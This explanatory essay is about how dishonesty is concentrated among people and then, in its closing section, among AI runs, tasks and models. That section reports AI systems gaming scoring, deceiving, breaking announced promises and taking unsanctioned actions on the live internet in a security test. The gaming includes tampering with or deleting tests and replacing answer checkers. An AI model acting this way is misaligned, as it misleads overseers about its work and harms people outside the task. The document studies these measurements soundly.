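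The researchers tried to separate honesty from generosity in two sessions with 44 people, where only 30 per cent of the deductions went back to the group. If people were declaring their earnings for the group's sake, they should have declared less in those sessions. Participants did not declare less, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

In the 2020 version, Duch and colleagues still argued that the discomfort of lying does not grow smoothly, but said they were not claiming that distinct types exist in the population. They reasoned that this discomfort may depend on the context, and that the effect of context may differ from person to person.

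### How maximal liars differed from the others

The 2018 paper offers other evidence that maximal and partial lying are distinct. The people best at the sums told maximal lies about 28 percentage points more often than the worst, and told partial lies and the truth less often. Their lying depended on their general ability, not on whether they had just had a good round.

Higher earnings don't seem to explain this. In some sessions, half the participants earned 200 units per sum and the other half earned 100, and the better-paid half were no more likely to declare nothing. People who are good with numbers may have been quicker to see that declaring nothing pays the most. Tiny declarations were more common among weaker performers. Someone who earns 1,500 units and declares 50 counts as a partial liar, despite keeping almost as much as they would by declaring nothing.

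Before the sums, participants divided 1,000 units between themselves and a stranger. Those who kept everything went on to tell maximal lies about 33 percentage points more often than those who gave a small amount. This could reflect selfishness instead of a willingness to lie, since lying about earnings took money from other participants. But those who kept everything were also more likely to claim the top number in a later die-roll task, where lying took no money from other participants (66 per cent did so, compared with 39 per cent of the others).

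Maximal lies took 4.3 seconds on average, honest declarations 10.5 and partial lies 12.7. Duch and colleagues suggest that partial liars may have felt torn between money and honesty. The times may also reflect how much work each choice took. A maximal liar declares nothing and types a zero, while an honest person has to enter the right figure and a partial liar has to invent one.

These differences could arise without separate types. If reluctance to lie varied continuously, and able or selfish people tended to have less of it, the people at one end would still differ on average from the people at the other. Partial liars fell between the other two groups in ability, as they would on a single scale. Other measures fit less neatly. Partial liars took the longest to decide, though that may only reflect the work involved. Men told partial lies about 9 percentage points less often than women,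 but were about equally likely to be honest. People who gave the stranger nothing told partial lies about 25 points less often than those who gave a little, but told the truth only about 8 points less often. Partial lying may therefore have some causes of its own, even if people do not divide into fixed groups.

### Opposite responses that cancel out

Each participant in the earnings game faced a single deduction rate for all ten rounds. The experiment therefore compared different groups of people and could not show how anyone would respond to a change in the rate, so a flat average across rates does not prove that individuals ignore incentives.

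Thielmann (2021), in *A Plea for Studying Qualitative Individual Differences by Default*, describes an experiment that she and Hilbig published in 2017 as *Does everyone have a price?* They gave each participant repeated chances to lie for amounts between 5 and 105 euros. "Corruptible" people became more willing to lie as the amount rose, while "small sinners" became less willing. A third group stayed honest at every amount, and "brazen liars" lied about equally readily for small and large sums. On average, the amount had no visible effect on willingness to lie.

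Suppose that, in a group of 100, 60 people never lie, 20 always do, 10 lie only for 105 euros and 10 lie only for 5 euros. A researcher who compares the share of liars at each amount will find no difference, because 30 people lie in both cases, even though 20 people lie at one amount and not the other.

Thielmann therefore argues that researchers should routinely look for such opposite responses, even when the average response is flat. She considers it premature to conclude from the flat averages in the meta-analyses that people don't weigh the gains from lying, because the corruptible group seems to weigh them.

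Small sinners also weaken the case for thresholds in the earnings game. Duch and colleagues' proof assumes that nobody lies less when lying pays more. If some participants would have hidden more of their earnings at a higher deduction and others less, the averages could have stayed flat without anyone having a fixed threshold.

### Twenty rounds with a record of every draw

In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) ran a longer experiment with 560 participants at the University of Rennes. Each round, they asked participants to open boxes on a screen and report the number in the first one, a new number from 1 to 6. The computer recorded what participants saw, and higher reports paid more. Participants were told that they would remain anonymous and that nobody would punish mistakes.

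Participants over-reported in 29 per cent of all rounds, and in 85 per cent of these cases they claimed a 6. Le Maux and colleagues also grouped people by how often they lied, regardless of how large the lies were.

| Payoff for reports of 1 to 6 | Never lied | Lied in some rounds | Lied in every round where it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 to €0.60 | 35.6% | 51.9% | 12.5% |
| €1 to €6 | 30.7% | 57.7% | 11.6% |
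| €4 to €24 | 48.1% | 46.5% | 5.4% |

Across the three payoff levels, 38 per cent of people never lied, 10 per cent always lied, and 52 per cent lied sometimes but told the truth at other times when a lie would have paid. If everyone had been equally likely to lie, fewer than one person in a thousand would have stayed honest for 20 rounds, so chance does not explain the honest group.

The Rennes result looks very different from the earnings game, where 78 per cent of people were consistent. Part of the difference comes from how honesty was defined. In Rennes, a single lie in 20 rounds moved someone out of the honest group, whereas a participant in the earnings game could lie twice in ten rounds and still count as honest.

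The tasks also differed in how much the temptation to lie varied. In the earnings game it was similar in every round, so a person with a fixed rule would usually make the same kind of choice. In Rennes, a person could gain five steps on the payoff scale by lying after a 1, but only one step after a 5. People lied about 30 percentage points more often after a 1 than after a 5.

A person who lies in some rounds but not others may still be following a stable rule. Someone who always claims a 6 after seeing a 1, 2 or 3 but is always honest after a 4 or 5 will lie in about 60 per cent of the rounds where lying pays. So will someone who has a 60 per cent chance of lying whichever of those numbers they see. The number seen fully predicts whether the first person lies but not whether the second does, so researchers can tell them apart only by comparing each person's lies with the numbers they saw.

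People may also change during a session. Among participants who learned nothing about the others' behaviour, lying was 8 to 11 percentage points more common in the last five rounds than in the first five. Maximal lying also rose by about 1.7 percentage points per round over the ten rounds of the earnings game. Someone who is honest at first and later starts to lie will have a mixed record despite having changed only once.

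Lying fell gradually from the lowest number to the highest, which is evidence that the population doesn't consist only of people who always lie and people who never do. It suggests that many people have an intermediate reluctance to lie, which varies from person to person. The gap in lying between a 1 and a 5 was similar at all three payoff levels, even though one step on the scale was worth 40 times as much at the highest level as at the lowest. People seem to have judged the temptation more by the numbers than by the euros, which may help explain why participants in the earnings game ignored the deduction rate.

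People lied less at the highest payoff level. Those who learned nothing about the other participants lied in about 32 per cent of rounds at both lower payoff levels and 20 per cent at the highest. Many people may have behaved like small sinners once a false 6 could earn 24 euros. But each person in Rennes faced only one payoff level, so we can't tell who would have changed their behaviour at a different level, or whether some would have lied more as payoffs rose. Le Maux and colleagues suggest that when the stakes were high, participants may have worried more about their reputation or the cost to the experimenters.

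Some participants also learned after each round what percentage of the four others in their group had reported honestly. Of these participants, 31 per cent never lied, compared with 46 per cent of those without this information. The share who lied whenever it paid was 10 per cent in both conditions. The information seems to have led some otherwise honest people to lie occasionally, without changing the share of constant liars.

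On average, the information raised lying by only about 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the payoff level, but this average may again combine opposite responses. Participants who overestimated how many others were lying lied in 48 per cent of rounds without the information and 40 per cent with it. Among those who underestimated how many were lying, the share rose from 13 to 28 per cent. The information also corrected people's beliefs and so changed who belonged to each group, which means these figures do not measure individual changes exactly.

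### From one task to another

Someone who behaves consistently for an hour in one game may behave differently elsewhere. Duch and colleagues tested this by having 444 of their participants roll a die in private at the end of the session and report the result, with higher reports earning more.

Maximal liars remained the most dishonest, and 64 per cent of them reported a 6. But many people who had consistently reported their earnings honestly lied about the die. Of these 102 people, 30 reported a 5 and 40 reported a 6. If all of them had been honest, about 34 would have reported a 5 or a 6, so about 36 lied to reach one of those numbers. That is roughly half of those expected to roll a 4 or less.

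The 117 consistent partial liars reported much the same numbers as the honest group and were no more likely to report a 5, the number a partial liar might be expected to choose. When participants then rolled a digital die that recorded the result, honest people and partial liars again behaved alike, while maximal liars still differed from both.

The researchers could see lies about earnings, and those lies took money from other participants, whereas nobody else saw the private roll. Some people who looked honest in the first game may have been avoiding a visible lie or protecting their group. This supports the suspicion that some people who are honest in observed games would lie in private.

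In *How often do you cheat?* (2024), Leisge, Kaczmarek and Schaefer compared three tasks in 63 people, most of them sports students at Saarland University in Germany. The participants looked for differences between 80 pairs of pictures, half of which were identical. They also threw balls into a bucket and counted their own hits, and held a chin-up position while timing themselves. Participants earned a few cents for every success or second, and a hidden camera recorded the throws and chin-ups.

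Eight people never over-reported, 28 did so in one task, 17 in two and 10 in all three. If cheating in one task were unrelated to cheating in another, and the overall rate were the same, the expected numbers would be about 9, 24, 23 and 7. The results are close to that, so whether someone cheated in one task did little to predict whether they would cheat in the next.

Leisge and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the extent of each person's dishonesty was stable. They tested whether its variation between tasks was significantly above a threshold they regarded as small. The average variation was more than twice this threshold. The difference was not significant, but in a sample of 63 that does not show that the variation was small.

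In their statistical models, differences between people that the personality questionnaires and gender did not capture accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in how much participants over-reported, but only about 2 per cent of the variation in whether they over-reported at all.

The figures for the separate tasks add up to 103 cases of over-reporting (37 with the pictures, 31 with the throws and 35 with the chin-ups), but the figures for individuals add up to only 92. The paper does not explain the difference.

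Honest mistakes may have made some people look less consistent than they were. One miscounted throw, one extra second or one imagined difference between two pictures was enough to classify a person as dishonest in that task. Under a stricter definition of dishonesty, some of the 28 people who over-reported in only one task might have been classified as honest in every task, as eight people were.

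## How much of all lying and loss comes from a few people

Counting dishonest people treats someone who adds one second to a chin-up the same as someone who adds thirty. To find out where most of the lies or losses come from, researchers also need to know how much the heaviest cheaters contribute to the total.

Suppose that 50 people in a group of 100 each steal $2, and a few others steal as much as they can.

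| Maximal cheaters | Most that one person can take | Taken by the 50 small cheaters | Taken by the maximal cheaters | Maximal cheaters' share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 | $100 | $20 | 17% |
| 20 | $10 | $100 | $200 | 67% |
| 2 | $1,000 | $100 | $2,000 | 95% |

In both the first and last rows, 52 people cheat, 50 of them only a little. The maximal cheaters' share of the loss rises from a sixth to nearly all because the ceiling is higher in the last row.

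A few people can also account for most of the lies. Among the milk sellers who rolled Bluetooth dice, one in eight told nearly 60 per cent of the lies. These nine strongly dishonest men exaggerated about 150 rolls between them, while the 27 weakly dishonest men exaggerated about 110.

### Ariely's twelve big cheaters

Dan Ariely, one of the researchers behind the matrix task, has claimed that small cheaters cost him far more in total than large ones. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that, of about 30,000 people his team had tested, 12 big cheaters had stolen a total of $150 and 18,000 little cheaters had stolen $36,000. In the experiment he described, participants shredded their answers and then earned a dollar for each question they said they had solved. According to Ariely, the shredder cut only the edges of the page, so the researchers could still count the correct answers.

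On these figures, a big cheater took $12.50 on average and a little cheater $2. The twelve big cheaters caused less than 0.5 per cent of the loss, partly because there were so few of them and partly because nobody could claim to have solved more questions than the sheet contained. Each would have had to steal $3,000 for the group to match the little cheaters' total.

Published experiments support the claim that small-scale cheating is common in tasks like this. Among Kaushik and colleagues' students who were paid per puzzle and shredded their sheets, 59 per cent lied, claiming 2.4 puzzles on average. These results are close to Ariely's figures of 60 per cent and $2.

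There is less support for the claim that big cheaters are so rare. They were one person in 2,500 in Ariely's figures, but about one in twelve of Friesen and Gangadharan's participants told a maximal lie. At that rate, 30,000 people would include 2,500 maximal liars. If each took $12.50, they would have stolen about $31,000, almost as much as all the little cheaters together. Friesen and Gangadharan's participants were paid in advance, which may have encouraged maximal lies, but Ariely's conclusion still depends heavily on one very small count.

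Ariely told Michigan Public in 2012 that his team had tested "maybe 30,000 people" and found "a dozen or so bad apples". These figures are rough, and the first published matrix experiment cannot confirm the count of bad apples because it did not identify individual cheaters.

Even if the totals are right, the $2 average may hide a mixture. If 16,000 of the little cheaters took $1 each and the other 2,000 took $10 each, they would still have stolen $36,000, but one-ninth of them would have taken more than half of it.

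### Underpaid tax in the UK

Ariely told Michigan Public that his tally was a good reflection of what happens in society. Tax returns are a useful test of this claim because some people can gain far more than $12.50 by misreporting their income.

The UK tax authority audits a small random sample of the people who file their own returns. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Who does and doesn't pay taxes* uses these audits to estimate how many people underpay and by how much. Auditors found that 36 per cent had paid too little. Those people owed an average of £2,320 more, equal to almost a third of the tax they had declared.

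Most of them owed much less than the average:

| Extra tax owed | Share of people who underpaid | Share of the missing revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Less than £1,000 | 60% | at most 26% |
| £1,000 to £10,000 | about 36% | at least 32% |
| More than £10,000 | less than 4% | 42% |

The 60, 4 and 42 per cent figures come from the institute, and the other figures follow from them and the average. The people in the bottom row, about 1.4 per cent of all those audited, owed at least £24,000 each on average.

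A briefing by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, describes a similar pattern in tax returns. About one in three filers underpay, by around £8 billion in total, and 2 per cent of filers owe most of it.

Most people who underpay do so by a fairly small amount, as Ariely's tally suggests, but a small minority causes a large part of the loss.

The audits do not show how much of the underpayment was deliberate. Advani's report for the institute counts anyone who owed more than they declared, including people who made honest mistakes. If small underpayments are more often mistakes than large ones, deliberate evasion is even more concentrated than the table shows. Auditors may also miss money hidden offshore or inside complicated businesses, which would make the largest evaders' share look too small.

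A large underpayment does not necessarily come from someone who hid a large share of their income. A partial liar who hides a tenth of a very high income can cost the government more than a maximal liar who hides everything they earn from a small business.

### Lies told in one day

Outside the laboratory, most research on who tells lies relies on self-reports. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) surveyed an online panel of about 1,000 adults chosen to resemble the US population. The questions about lying appeared between questions about cat litter and water softeners. Respondents read a broad definition of lying, which included lies that protect other people and true statements that leave out essential details. They then entered how many lies they had told family, friends, business contacts, acquaintances and strangers in the past 24 hours.

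Respondents reported an average of 1.65 lies a day, which agrees with the common claim that people lie once or twice a day. But 60 per cent reported no lies at all, and 32 per cent reported between one and five. Half of all lies came from 5.3 per cent of respondents, who told nearly 16 each, and the top 1 per cent told 23 per cent of all lies.

In *A few prolific liars in Japan*, Daiku, Serota and Levine (2021) asked 305 university students the same questions. Eleven per cent told 59 per cent of the lies. That figure depends heavily on a few extreme answers. One student reported 150 lies, a sixth of the total, and the researchers had already excluded someone who reported more than 10,000. When they left out students who doubted their own counts, the highest answer was 37, and 7 per cent of the remaining students told 47 per cent of the lies.

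A one-day survey cannot separate habitual liars from people who happened to lie a lot that day. Suppose 100 people each tell seven lies on one day of the week and none on the other six. In a one-day survey, about 14 of them will account for all the lies, even though everyone lies equally often over the week.

Many of the people who reported no lies in the one-day surveys do lie at other times. In Japan, three quarters of the students who reported no lies said they had lied within the past week, so about nine in ten of all the students had done so. Serota and colleagues also reanalysed a 1996 diary study by DePaulo and others, in which 76 of 77 students lied at least once in a week. The seven heaviest liars, 9 per cent of the group, told 26 per cent of the lies, a much smaller share than the heaviest liars told in the one-day surveys.

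### Habitual liars and bad days

A longer diary makes it easier to tell the two explanations apart. For *Unpacking variation in lie prevalence*, Serota, Levine and Docan-Morgan (2021) asked 632 people to record their lies every day for 91 days. They recorded more than 116,000 lies, an average of about two per person per day. Roughly three quarters of the participants consistently told few lies, usually zero to two a day.

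Stable differences between people accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in daily lies, and day-to-day changes within the same person accounted for the other 42 per cent. The first figure would have been close to zero if everyone had lied equally often over the three months and differed only in which days they lied more. So habitual liars exist, but one day's count is an unreliable way to identify them.

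According to the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse's *How often do people lie?* (2024), the top 1 per cent, about six people, averaged 17 lies a day. They would have told about 8 per cent of all the lies, compared with 23 per cent for the top 1 per cent in the one-day US survey. The two samples differ in other ways, but a lower share would be expected when one day of unusually frequent lying is not enough to put someone among the heaviest liars.

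The University of Alabama at Birmingham (2021) reports that about 6 per cent of participants averaged more than six lies a day. Together with the figure for the top 1 per cent, this means they told at least 23 per cent of the lies. The University of Wisconsin-La Crosse also mentions a group of 6 per cent, but describes them as people who lied little on average but occasionally had days when they lied much more. These may be two separate groups, or one university may have misdescribed the result.

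Even habitual liars told few lies on some days. The heaviest liars varied more from day to day in how often they lied than other participants did, and only the 1 per cent who almost never lied were consistent throughout.

Most of these lies were very different from a false report in a die-roll task. Participants described 89 per cent of them as little white lies, such as pretending to like a gift. They told 21 per cent to avoid someone, 20 per cent as a joke and only 9 per cent for personal gain. Someone who tells a large share of the lies may therefore cause little of the harm.

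Some evidence suggests that frequent liars also tell a greater number of big lies. Serota and Levine (2014) repeated the one-day survey in the UK and classed 9.7 per cent of respondents as prolific liars. The Psychologist reports that these people told an average of 2.86 big lies a day, compared with 0.15 for everyday liars. On those figures, about one person in ten told roughly two thirds of the big lies.

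### Asking liars about their lies

All these counts depend on people telling the truth about how often they lie. Lying is more concentrated than the surveys suggest if the heaviest liars understate their lies, and less concentrated if some of them boast or guess wildly.

Serota and colleagues thought widespread under-reporting was unlikely because their survey average was well above the 0.97 lies a day that adults outside the university recorded in the 1996 diary study, even though people usually admit to more in diaries than in surveys. This is only modest reassurance, since the two groups may have lied at different rates. A high average also doesn't show whether the heaviest liars gave accurate numbers.

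A better test is to compare what people admit with what they do. Halevy, Shalvi and Verschuere (2014), in *Being honest about dishonesty*, asked 527 students in the Netherlands how often they had lied in the past 24 hours. Forty-one per cent reported no lies, and 5 per cent told 40 per cent of all the lies (University of Amsterdam, *Many liars prove honest about their dishonesty*, 2013). The researchers then invited students to do a private die-roll task in a laboratory. Students who had admitted to lying more often won more, and luck was unlikely to explain such high winnings.

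On its own, the average report of 3.63 in this task could have come from a few heavy liars or from everyone slightly overstating their rolls. The link with the survey fits the first explanation better, because it suggests that the self-described frequent liars did a disproportionate share of the cheating.

Halevy and colleagues suggest that frequent liars admit to lying because it does not trouble them. Frequent liars also scored higher on psychopathic traits, such as being manipulative and insensitive. But a positive correlation between reported and actual lying does not show that someone who reports ten lies told ten, or that everyone who reports none is honest.

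Other researchers have found weaker links. In *From vulnerability to duplicity*, Markowitz (2025) asked 784 US students how many white lies and big lies they told on a typical day. The students then had two minutes to unscramble eight sets of letters. Three of the sets could not form the intended kind of English word, so Markowitz counted any claim to have solved them as cheating. Students who admitted to more big lies cheated slightly more (a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for white lies was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

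*What Deters Crime?* compares how likely people in five countries said they were to commit seven illegal acts with what they reported in a die task. The correlation was 0.08 overall, but higher in Germany and the United States. In *Lying about money and game points by men and women*, people who said they often lied hid more points in a game, but not more money.

Some of these correlations may be low because the tasks measure cheating poorly. A task with three impossible puzzles, for example, can only divide people into four levels of dishonesty. But Markowitz used the same task for both kinds of lie, so a poor measure does not easily explain why only big lies were related to cheating. Almost nine in ten lies in the three-month diary were white lies, so the people who recorded the most lies may not be the ones who would take the most money in a die-roll task.

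## How rule-breaking is spread across the runs, tasks and versions of AI systems

In a die-roll experiment, the average amount of lying may be typical of individual participants or may combine very different ones. The same question arises when an AI system breaks the rules in 1 per cent of tests, but it is less clear whether the individuals to compare should be runs, tasks or versions of the system.

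Much of the research is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to fix a program might delete the test that reveals the bug. Other studies are about deceptive answers and broken promises.

### What can play the part of the individual

The smallest unit that could count as an individual is a run, one complete attempt by an AI system at one task. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may do a task honestly in one run and cheat in the next.

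Kinds of tasks or prompts (the written instructions a model receives) can also be treated as the individuals in the mixture. For example, a model may handle nearly every request honestly but cheat whenever it can edit the tests that decide its score.

The trained model could also count as the individual. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and every copy of the model uses the same weights. Models from different developers may cheat at very different rates.

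Developers can also train several models in the same way from different random starting points, or seeds. If some of these models cheat and others don't, the training method produces a mixture.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 models on 100 kinds of task, with many runs of each combination, and the models take 1 per cent of everything they could have gained by cheating. After finding one run that breaks the rules, the laboratory tests again. The chance that the next run also breaks them depends on where the 1 per cent comes from:

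| Source of the 1 per cent | Same model, same task | Same model, new task | New model, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run takes 1% of the possible gain | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One run in 100, at random, takes everything | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Every model takes everything on one task in 100 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| One model in 100 takes everything on every task | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Repeating the same test would show whether the violations are scattered at random, but not whether they come from the task or the model. To separate the two, the laboratory has to vary the task and the model independently.

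The difference also matters to customers. If one model in 100 always cheats and the others never do, only that model's users will see violations, and they will see them on every run. If all models cheat on one kind of task, anyone who needs that task done will get a violation every time, whichever model they choose.

### Tasks and prompts

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six games from economics. In each prompt, the researchers told the model what it and the other players had publicly announced they would do, then asked for its choice. They counted any choice that differed from the model's announcement as a lie. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make the promises they broke.

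The average lying rate was 56.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B both had exactly this average, but they lied in different games. These are the rates with three players, along with those of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B:

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| Diner's Dilemma | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| El Farol Bar | 100% | 83% | 100% |
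| Tragedy of the Commons | 52% | 55% | 42% |
| Public Goods | 42% | 83% | 0% |
| Weakest Link | 50% | 50% | 3% |

In Public Goods, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. With three players, each token in the pool pays every player half a token, so a player always gains by contributing less than they announced. Four of the nine models lied in 83 per cent of scenarios, the rate expected if they lied whenever they had announced a contribution above zero. Qwen3-30B kept its word in all 66 scenarios. The nine models averaged 56 per cent, but none was within five points of that average.

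Some of these lies look more like poor reasoning than dishonesty, because they would have left the liar worse off. In El Farol Bar, players want to go to the bar only if fewer than half of them will be there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B did the opposite of what they had announced in all six scenarios. If everyone else had kept their word, this would have gained them money in three scenarios and lost them money in the other three.

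Some tasks can lead a model to cheat every time. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, which implies that the model cheated in every attempt at them. METR does not give the number of cheating runs. It believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

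People can also ask an AI system to cheat in their prompts. For *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report ten die rolls on their behalf. Higher reports earned these people more money. They described about 75 per cent of their instructions as requests for honesty, 10 per cent as requests for partial cheating and 15 per cent as requests for full cheating, which meant reporting a six every time.

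When told to report honestly, the language models almost always did. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time. Results were less consistent when the models were told to cheat partially, perhaps because those instructions were less clear.

A single model could report like an honest agent, a partial liar or a maximal liar, depending mainly on what someone had asked it to do. Someone who saw only the reports might therefore think they came from a population containing all three types. The experiment does not show how often these models, all from 2024 or earlier, would lie about a die roll without being asked to.

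### Runs of the same task

Researchers need many runs of one model on the same tasks to separate the effect of the task from differences between runs. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected such data from Qwen3-8B, a small model that wrote programs to solve coding problems. In some versions of the task, the model could also change the tests that checked its work. The researchers labelled each run by whether it contained a shortcut, such as a tampered test or an answer copied directly into the program. Another AI model made this judgement for most runs.

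In the data held out for evaluation, 7,944 of 40,552 runs (20 per cent) contained a shortcut. The 40,552 runs covered 315 problems, an average of nearly 130 each. On 239 of the problems, the model took a shortcut in some runs and not in others, so the problem alone did not determine whether it cheated.

The model was more likely to take a shortcut on some problems than on others. If it had been equally likely to take one on every problem, practically all 315 would have had runs with and without shortcuts. Only 239 did, and on the other 76, either every run contained a shortcut or none did. The figure of 239 may be too high, because one wrong label can make a problem look mixed. When the researchers checked 305 runs by hand with help from an AI model, they disagreed with 3 per cent of the labels.

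Deceptive answers to moral dilemmas also vary between runs. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models to choose between an honest and a deceptive option in situations such as receiving praise for a teammate's work. The models reasoned about each dilemma and answered it five times. When a model's first answer was deceptive, it often switched to the honest option in the repeats, but it rarely changed an honest first answer.

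Repeating a dilemma with the same model is like asking the same participant to report a second coin flip. Suppose a model deceives 20 per cent of the time. If it always deceives in one fifth of the dilemmas and never in the rest, no answer will change on a repeat. If it has a 20 per cent chance of deceiving in every dilemma, 80 per cent of the repeats after a deceptive answer will be honest. The frequent changes suggest that much of the deception varied from run to run within the same dilemma.

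Yuan and colleagues conclude that deceptive answers are less stable inside the model. Deceptive answers changed more often than honest ones across repeats, and also when random noise was added to the model's internal calculations. Part of the difference between repeats would be expected because honest answers were more common overall. If a model gave deceptive answers at random 20 per cent of the time, a repeat would differ from an honest answer 20 per cent of the time and from a deceptive answer 80 per cent of the time, even if deceptive answers were not inherently unstable.

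Rewording a dilemma without changing its meaning also turned many deceptive answers into honest ones. If researchers treat each prompt as an individual, its "type" may therefore depend on small details of wording. Reasoning before answering made models more honest, but mostly on different dilemmas. Of the dilemmas where it made at least one of two models more honest, it did so for both in only about 17 per cent on average.

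The most serious differences between runs come from a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and the AI agents had to work through its many steps on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. These actions all occurred in 10 of the 122 runs.

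| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The average was 0.16 actions per run, but 112 runs had none and the other ten averaged nearly two. The actions were also concentrated within a single model's runs. Mythos 5's 17 actions occurred in only nine of its 43 runs, while a random spread would have put at least one in about 14. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained line of activity.

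Some of the differences between these runs may have been differences between tasks, because a mistake in the prompt made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the intended limits in a number of runs. The mistake cannot fully explain the results, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs, but this does not show that they never would.

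A model can also start cheating partway through a single run. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes an experiment in which models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, and kept a memory of the earlier games. They could cheat by finding the hidden solution. Models often played several games before they first cheated, and after that they were much more likely to cheat again.

If a model discovers the trick in the sixth of ten games and uses it from then on, the run will contain five honest games and five dishonest ones. The model will look like an occasional cheat, although it changed its behaviour only once. The same problem arose with participants in Rennes who were honest at first and later began to lie.

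The high rate of repeat cheating may mean that a first success led to later ones, but it could also arise if some runs or models were prone to cheating from the start and accounted for most of both the first and later violations. To separate these explanations, researchers could show the trick to a randomly chosen half of the runs before the first game. If those runs cheated much more than the others, discovering the trick would be an important part of the cause.

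### Models trained alike

Researchers cannot tell from differences between runs of one model whether repeating its training would produce a similar model. They have to repeat the training with several seeds and test each resulting model separately.

An average across seeds could hide a mixture. Suppose a developer trains ten models that differ only in their random seed, with a penalty for taking shortcuts. Two of them cheat in 90 per cent of their runs and the other eight never cheat. The average rate is 18 per cent, but none of the ten models cheats at close to that rate. A researcher who had trained only one model would conclude that the penalty worked or that it failed, depending on the seed.

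Even ten seeds would be too few to estimate the share of cheating models precisely. If two of the ten models cheated, that would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

Jiang and colleagues tested penalties for shortcuts in reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Strong penalties reduced the share of passing solutions that involved cheating from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent. If 5 per cent were an average over many training runs with different random seeds, it could mean that every model still cheated occasionally or that one model in 20 cheated all the time.

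Some trained models cheat almost all the time. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares two models that learned to hack in a simple arithmetic and programming task. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned this through reinforcement learning alone. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first needed to train on worked examples, some of which contained hacks, but its hacking rate then peaked at about 96 per cent.

The two models also cheated in different ways. The larger one always replaced the program that checked its answer, while the smaller one usually changed the problem to fit an answer it could reach. So "this model hacks" can describe quite different habits. Because the models differed in both size and training, their results do not show what changing only the seed would do.

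### How scoring can hide a minority of runs

Shi and colleagues ran each scenario five times and took the most common choice as the model's decision. This is a reasonable way to find out what a model usually does, but it can remove rare lies from the results.

In a game with two options, a scenario counts as a lie only if the model lies in at least three of the five runs. A model that lies in 10 per cent of runs would reach that threshold in about 0.9 per cent of scenarios. Counting every scenario with at least one lie would instead give 41 per cent.

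| Lies in individual runs | Scenarios scored as lies by majority vote | Scenarios with at least one lie in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 41% |
| 30% | 16% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 90% | 99% | almost 100% |

These figures assume that the model is equally likely to lie in every scenario. If it always lies in one scenario in ten and never in the others, its average and the majority vote will both be 10 per cent. So the vote preserves differences between scenarios and hides rare lies within them. It also exaggerates frequent lying, since a model that lies in 90 per cent of runs will appear to lie in 99 per cent of scenarios.

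In games with six options, the honest choice can win the vote even when the model lies in most of the runs. For example, if a model keeps its word in two runs and breaks it in three, using a different number for each lie, the honest choice wins with two votes.

The vote across five runs probably hides more variation in some models than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choice in all five runs in 92.7 per cent of scenarios, so the vote hid little of it. Qwen3-30B did so in only 22.2 per cent. Its true lying rate cannot be worked out from this figure, because some of its disagreements would have been between two different lies, but the rate in individual runs could be well above or below its reported average of 29.4 per cent.

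Researchers also miss violations when they count only the successful ones. In Jiang and colleagues' coding tasks, a model might tamper with one test and still fail another, so the run would look like an ordinary failure. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained to recognise successful exploits were poor at recognising attempts. Depending on the detector, they scored a run containing a shortcut above one without a shortcut between 13 and 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Detectors trained on all attempts did so at least 96 per cent of the time.

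Rule-breaking can also distort measurements of ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the answer depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
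| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts makes the model look more capable if it cheats mainly on tasks it cannot solve, because many of its failures are removed.

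### Where the comparison with people fails

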